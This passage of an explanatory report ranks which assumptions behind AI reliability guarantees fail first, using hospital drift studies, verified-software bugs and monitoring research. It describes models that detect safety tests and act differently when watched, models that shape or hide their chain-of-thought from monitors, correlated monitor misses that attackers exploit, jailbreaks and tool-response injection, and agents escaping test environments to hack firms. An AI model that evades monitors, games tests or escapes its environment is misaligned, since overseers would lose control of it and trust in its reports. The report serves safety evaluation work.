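For many systems nobody learns the outcome until it is too late to act on it. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within 14 days has to wait up to 14 days to find out whether each prediction was right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that looks only at the inputs and at how firmly the model holds its predictions:

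1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class. The average gives the model's prediction, and random draws from the range give alternative predictions.
2. The developer takes many batches of held-out inputs from the original source. For each batch, the program draws several sets of alternative predictions and records the highest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model.
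3. In use, the program does the same with a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

If the data haven't changed, each check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that runs D3M every week should expect two or three a year. This guarantee is weaker than Singh's, where α covers the whole deployment.

D3M is guaranteed to detect a real failure only under assumptions about how the data shifted and how the true labels relate to the inputs. Like the bets on exchangeability that use only the inputs, D3M can't detect a change in how the labels depend on the inputs. If a new treatment saves many patients who would previously have died, but their records look like those of earlier patients, the alternatives disagree with the model no more often than before, so D3M misses the change.

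Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart disease records, photographs, tissue slides and a large set of hospital admissions. They report that it detected harmful shifts about as well as earlier methods and raised few false alarms on harmless ones. These results support their assumptions for the kinds of shift in those datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as "model agnostic", provided the main part of the model can be trained by gradient descent. The model also needs the special last layer, so an operator with only black-box access can't add D3M to a finished product. The alternatives differ from the model only in that layer and mostly agreed with it, so the researchers had to add randomness. If the earlier layers don't respond to the feature that has changed, all the alternatives may confidently make the same mistake.

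### Two monitors can miss the same attack

Developers usually combine several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 5% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The chance that both miss is 5% times the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses. That share is 5%, giving a combined miss rate of 0.25%, only if the misses are independent.

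| How the misses overlap | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| The monitors never miss the same attack | 0% |
| The misses are independent | 0.25% |
| Both always miss the same 4% of attacks, and are independent on the rest | 4.01% |
| Both miss exactly the same attacks | 5% |

Each monitor has the same 5% miss rate in every row, so testing them separately can't show which row applies. Adding more monitors doesn't help in the last row. An attacker who can choose among attacks will also look for one that both monitors miss.

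Wan and colleagues add the chances of error at each step, which gives a valid upper limit on the chance of any error, however the errors are related. Multiplying two monitors' miss rates can understate how often both miss the same attack, so justifying the product requires running the same attacks past both monitors and counting the joint misses. By the rule of three, supporting a joint miss rate of 0.25% takes about 1,200 attacks with no joint miss, and those attacks have to resemble the ones the system will face.

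The arithmetic in the table also assumes that both monitors examine everything. If the second examines only what the first flags, an attack has to get past just one of them, and the combined miss rate is between 5% and 10%.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a real system with four automated layers: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to the findings. Layers that use different evidence are less likely to miss all the same problems. But monika_j and Hobbhahn note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and models with similar training may well miss similar things.

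monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors can be trusted. These claims can fail separately. A monitor that catches everything it sees gives no protection on a system where nobody has installed it.

### Models that recognise tests

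Singh's adversary is an outsider who learns when the test ends. A model that can tell a test from real use has the same information without outside help. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell the difference. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

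A test can understate a model's failure rate even if the model recognises only some of the test requests. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests when it believes they are real and never fails when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 90% of test requests, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more trials would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Singh cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which, according to its title, evaluation awareness "has limited effect on behaviour". But an evaluator can no longer defend the zero-failure bound by assuming that the model can't tell a test from real use. More realistic tests help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

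### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read these steps for signs of a harmful plan. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading AI companies and AISI called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later study, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions.

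A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is going to do. This is an assumption about the model, which model-agnostic guarantees are supposed to avoid. It can fail if the model doesn't need to write down the relevant steps or can control what it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported the reassuring results that models were surprisingly bad at shaping their reasoning on request, and that training after the initial stage made them worse at it. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning, a part of that later training, can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. Models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing out steps. Wang and colleagues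 expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, although they call both of their measures imperfect proxies.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning and are better at leaving out particular content when told to. Because the tests explicitly instructed models to leave content out, they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, also states that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

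A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. A company that measures a 5% miss rate on this year's model has to measure again when it installs next year's, even if the monitor is unchanged. Singh's outcome monitor doesn't have this problem, because it never uses the model's reasoning, but it can respond only to harm that has already happened.

Even when a model has to reason in writing to do a task, a monitor may be able to follow the calculation and still miss what influenced the result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes the steps a model took from the reasons why it gave an answer.

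*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition failed in 5% of cases, monitoring would fail in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on how much the failures overlap. The paper proposes a separate indicator for each condition, so that when several indicators get worse together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down.

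## Which of these assumptions fail first in practice?

No study appears to have compared all four families of guarantee and ranked their assumptions by how soon they fail. The nearest is *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, which compares formal verification with conformal prediction. It concludes that neither is a stronger version of the other. Verification covers every case within a written specification, while conformal prediction gives a probability that depends on exchangeable data. Any ranking is therefore a judgement based on hospital records, software bugs, company incident reports and laboratory attacks, which are evidence of different things.

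Five questions matter for the order:

- Does ordinary use break the assumption, or does it take an attacker?
- How soon does it break?
- Would anyone notice?
- Can someone check the assumption or enforce it?
- How fast does the guarantee weaken once the assumption is false?

The assumption about arithmetic is usually false from the first run, because most verifiers calculate with exact numbers and deployed networks round. But this early failure is misleading, because in Murray's tests on normally trained networks, rounding mattered only at radii far smaller than anyone uses.

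### Hospital systems that nobody changed

In the most detailed field record, *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their input definitions or their decision thresholds during that time.

Kopanitsa's main measure was statistical calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual frequencies, which is unrelated to a calibration set. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

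| What the system predicts | Delay before the outcome is known | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later | AUROC before release | AUROC, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
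| Bad outcomes after a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

If the slope were the only error, a slope of 0.71 would mean that a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 73%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%. In the first three months, the average slope had already fallen by 0.08 while the average AUROC had fallen by only 0.01, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

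The decline was most closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results. It was only weakly associated with patients' demographics, so reweighting for a new mix of patients probably wouldn't have helped much. Kopanitsa doesn't claim that these associations show the cause.

Kopanitsa's results show that later patients weren't exchangeable with the validation patients, but not how far conformal coverage would have dropped, because the study didn't measure it. Some of the initial decline in performance could also be an illusion, if developers had picked models that happened to do unusually well in validation. That wouldn't explain why all four kept getting worse after the sixth month.

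Other records show that the speed varies widely. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three clinical models on data from 2014 to 2023. Accuracy and calibration worsened in all three, but the readmission model needed recalibrating six times and the mortality model only twice, last in 2018. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall in AUROC when a hospital put a model that predicts deaths after surgery into live use. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns that this isn't the share of deployed tools that will degrade.

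Moving a model to a new site can break the assumption immediately. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a widely used sepsis model in 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so the first site would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used the second site's threshold. Each site had tuned the model on its own patients, which may explain part of the difference in thresholds.

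The guarantees are reliable when the data match. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) tested certificates that limit the error rate of classifiers for signals such as machine sounds. With exchangeable data, only 2 of 3,000 runs on real scores exceeded the limit, although the method allowed up to 10% to do so. Exchangeability fails when an operator calibrates a threshold on some types of machine and then uses it on others.

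Hospitals can detect some of these changes before they know the outcomes. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a monitor found shifts in demographics, admission sources and laboratory tests in data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, without using outcome labels. Updating the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

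### Systems that pass a test and then change

Singh compares an attacker who waits for certification to a defeat device, software that makes a car behave differently during an official test. Every vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's software detected the test from steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

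Some of the affected models date from 2009, and the EPA issued its notice in September 2015. Repeating the laboratory test would have kept giving clean results, because the software detected the test's fixed procedure.

Cheating of this kind takes someone with a motive and control of the product. But a system can also change after a test because its developer keeps improving it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, within about six weeks in 2026:

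- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent forgot why it had made earlier decisions.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

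Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's internal use of the product and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The memory bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

Developers who connected directly to the same models were unaffected, so a test of the model alone could have stayed accurate while a test of the whole product went out of date. These were losses in coding quality, not safety failures, but an equally small change to an instruction could also affect safety.

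### Bugs where the proof stops

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined software with much stronger guarantees than any neural network has. They studied three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers, each with a computer-checked proof. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
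|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. By contrast, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered.

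Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code needed only an ordinary event to trigger them, such as a lost packet, a crashed server or a copy that had fallen behind. The other two depended on what a client sent. In one case, the program assumed that a single network read would return a whole request, and it crashed when only part of one had arrived.

The worst tool bug disabled the checker. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, the build tool misread the output and reported the software as verified, even if the software contained a plainly false statement. The researchers discovered this when incompatible files in the package made the proof program crash.

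The faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were typically only a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes and the study concentrated on their source code, so the proportions may differ in other software. If AI guarantees follow the same pattern, many of their failures will be in the scorers, data feeds and access controls around the theorem.

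A language model's computing environment can fail in a similar way. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that made Anthropic's models give worse answers. One sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour. Another, in the compiler that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. No attacker was involved, and the errors were far larger than ordinary rounding would produce.

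### An order for a typical deployment

This evidence suggests that the match between old and new data fails first and the assumption about later behaviour second. Checker errors probably rank above attacks outside the certified set, because a checker can make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. The sixth assumption in the table, that the system can act only through the route someone checks, matters mainly for agents.

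| Assumption | Ordinary use or attacker? | How soon? | Would anyone notice? | Can someone check or enforce it? | How fast does the guarantee weaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data in use match the calibration data | Ordinary use | Within three months in Kopanitsa's systems | Often late, because outcomes take days or weeks | Partly: monitors can detect new inputs, but not every change in the right answers | Gradually: precision fell to 75.3% in Priye and colleagues' test with 30% out-of-scope requests, and wrong peers cut coverage from 90% to 74% in Hu and Su's |
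| 2. Behaviour after assessment matches behaviour during it | Either | At the next update, or as soon as an attacker learns that the test is over | Sometimes: users noticed the changes to Claude Code before its evaluations did | Partly: an operator can freeze the version but not an outside attacker | At once: Singh's attacker caused 96 violations in 192 tasks after every system had passed |
| 3. The checker is as strong as the proof requires | Either | From the first use | Rarely, because a missed error looks like a pass | With difficulty: nobody can directly measure Morgana's relative success rate | Gradually: halving that rate doubles the errors the theorem must allow for |
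| 4. Attackers stay within the certified set | Attacker | At the first serious attempt | Rarely: Ghiasi and colleagues' altered images received certificates too | Rarely: an upload form accepts any picture | At once: nothing is certain beyond the radius |
| 5. The deployed arithmetic matches the verified one | Ordinary use, but tampering does more damage | From the first run | Rarely for rounding, sometimes for larger bugs | Yes, at a cost in speed and engineering | Hardly at all for ordinary rounding, but completely for Szász and colleagues' altered network |
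| 6. The system acts only through the checked route | Either | At the first gap in the access controls | Sometimes, if it damages another system | Partly: an operator can restrict access and test the barriers | At once: the guarantee doesn't cover other routes |

First place in this ranking is the most certain, because operators can delay updates and keep a product away from the public, but they can't stop hospitals from changing how they record data or customers from asking new questions. Third place is the least certain. Bugs in verification tools show that checkers fail in ordinary use, but nobody seems to have measured how often a deployed AI system produces wrong answers that its checker can't recognise.

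Anthropic's memory bug is a small piece of evidence that a checker's strength can matter even when nobody is trying to deceive it. When the company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes, with access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

### How often do attackers bother?

Laboratory attacks may make the fourth assumption look weaker than it is in practice. Researchers often give the attacker the network's weights, many attempts or the correct answers. A 98% success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and none of these experiments measured how often people attempt them. If one input in a million is an attack, ordinary changes in the data will probably cause far more errors than attacks will.

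This objection is strongest where attackers gain little and can't easily reach the system. A public service that handles a million requests a day faces 100 attacks a day even if only one request in 10,000 is an attack. Attackers can also share what works, and Cullen and colleagues note that they may be able to sidestep the usual certificates just by rotating or shifting an image.

Silent failures introduce the opposite error, because many cases of ordinary decline may go unrecorded. An institution that never compares a model's predictions with outcomes has no measured decline to report. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* says that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, so a model may stay in use while it gets worse. People interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*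 commonly reported that models' performance drifted.

The two biases don't cancel exactly. Attacks may also be undercounted, because successful attackers have reasons to keep quiet, as the years before the Volkswagen notice show. Published hospital studies could exaggerate decline if researchers are less interested in writing about a model that keeps working. A better estimate would require choosing a list of deployed systems before anyone knew which had failed, then running the same checks on each.

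Until someone collects such data, any judgment about whether ordinary failures or attacks come first has to depend on who can reach the system and what they could gain.

### A hospital, a chatbot and an agent

| Place | Hospital classifier | Public chatbot | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching data | Attackers within the set | Checked route |
| 2 | Later behaviour | Later behaviour | Later behaviour |
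| 3 | Strong checker | Matching data | Attackers within the set |
| 4 | Matching arithmetic | Strong checker | Matching data |
| 5 | Attackers within the set | Matching arithmetic | Strong checker |
| 6 | Checked route | Checked route | Matching arithmetic |

The top two rankings in each column have more evidence behind them than the rest. The hospital classifier is assumed to run on an internal network and only give advice, and the chatbot is assumed to have no tools.

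The hospital's practical problem is that confirming a failure takes time. Outcomes for Kopanitsa's scan-based system took up to 30 days to arrive. At about 100 predictions a day, the system could make about 3,000 predictions before the hospital knew how all of the first day's had turned out. Missing and late inputs are visible immediately, so they can prompt a check sooner. The hospital should also recalibrate after a change in laboratory equipment or record-keeping, even if its patients are the same.

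A chatbot faces attackers from its first day, because anyone can type anything into it. The 100 public jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues tested needed no adaptation to the defences. A guarantee about the average failure rate can still hold when such attacks succeed. If attacks make up 0.01% of requests and all of them succeed, the overall failure rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, but a service with a million requests a day gives 100 harmful answers daily. The operator therefore has to measure the success rate of attacks separately, and repeat the measurement after changes to the instructions or default settings, which came only weeks apart in Claude Code.

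The assumption that an agent stays inside its boundary can fail before the agent is deployed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that agents got out of test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms. The European Union could open formal investigations in December. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes the case as the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

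These incidents show that the assumption can fail without an outside attacker, though they don't show how often agents escape. Neither Wan and colleagues' gate nor Singh's monitor would help against actions that bypassed it.

Agents also make the other assumptions harder to satisfy. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so the steps within a task aren't exchangeable. It also reads web pages and messages that an attacker may have written, and in Singh's banking tests the attack arrived through a tool's response. An operator can limit some of the damage with spending caps and restricted accounts, but only if the agent can't get around them, so these limits need testing before anyone relies on a failure rate measured with them in place.
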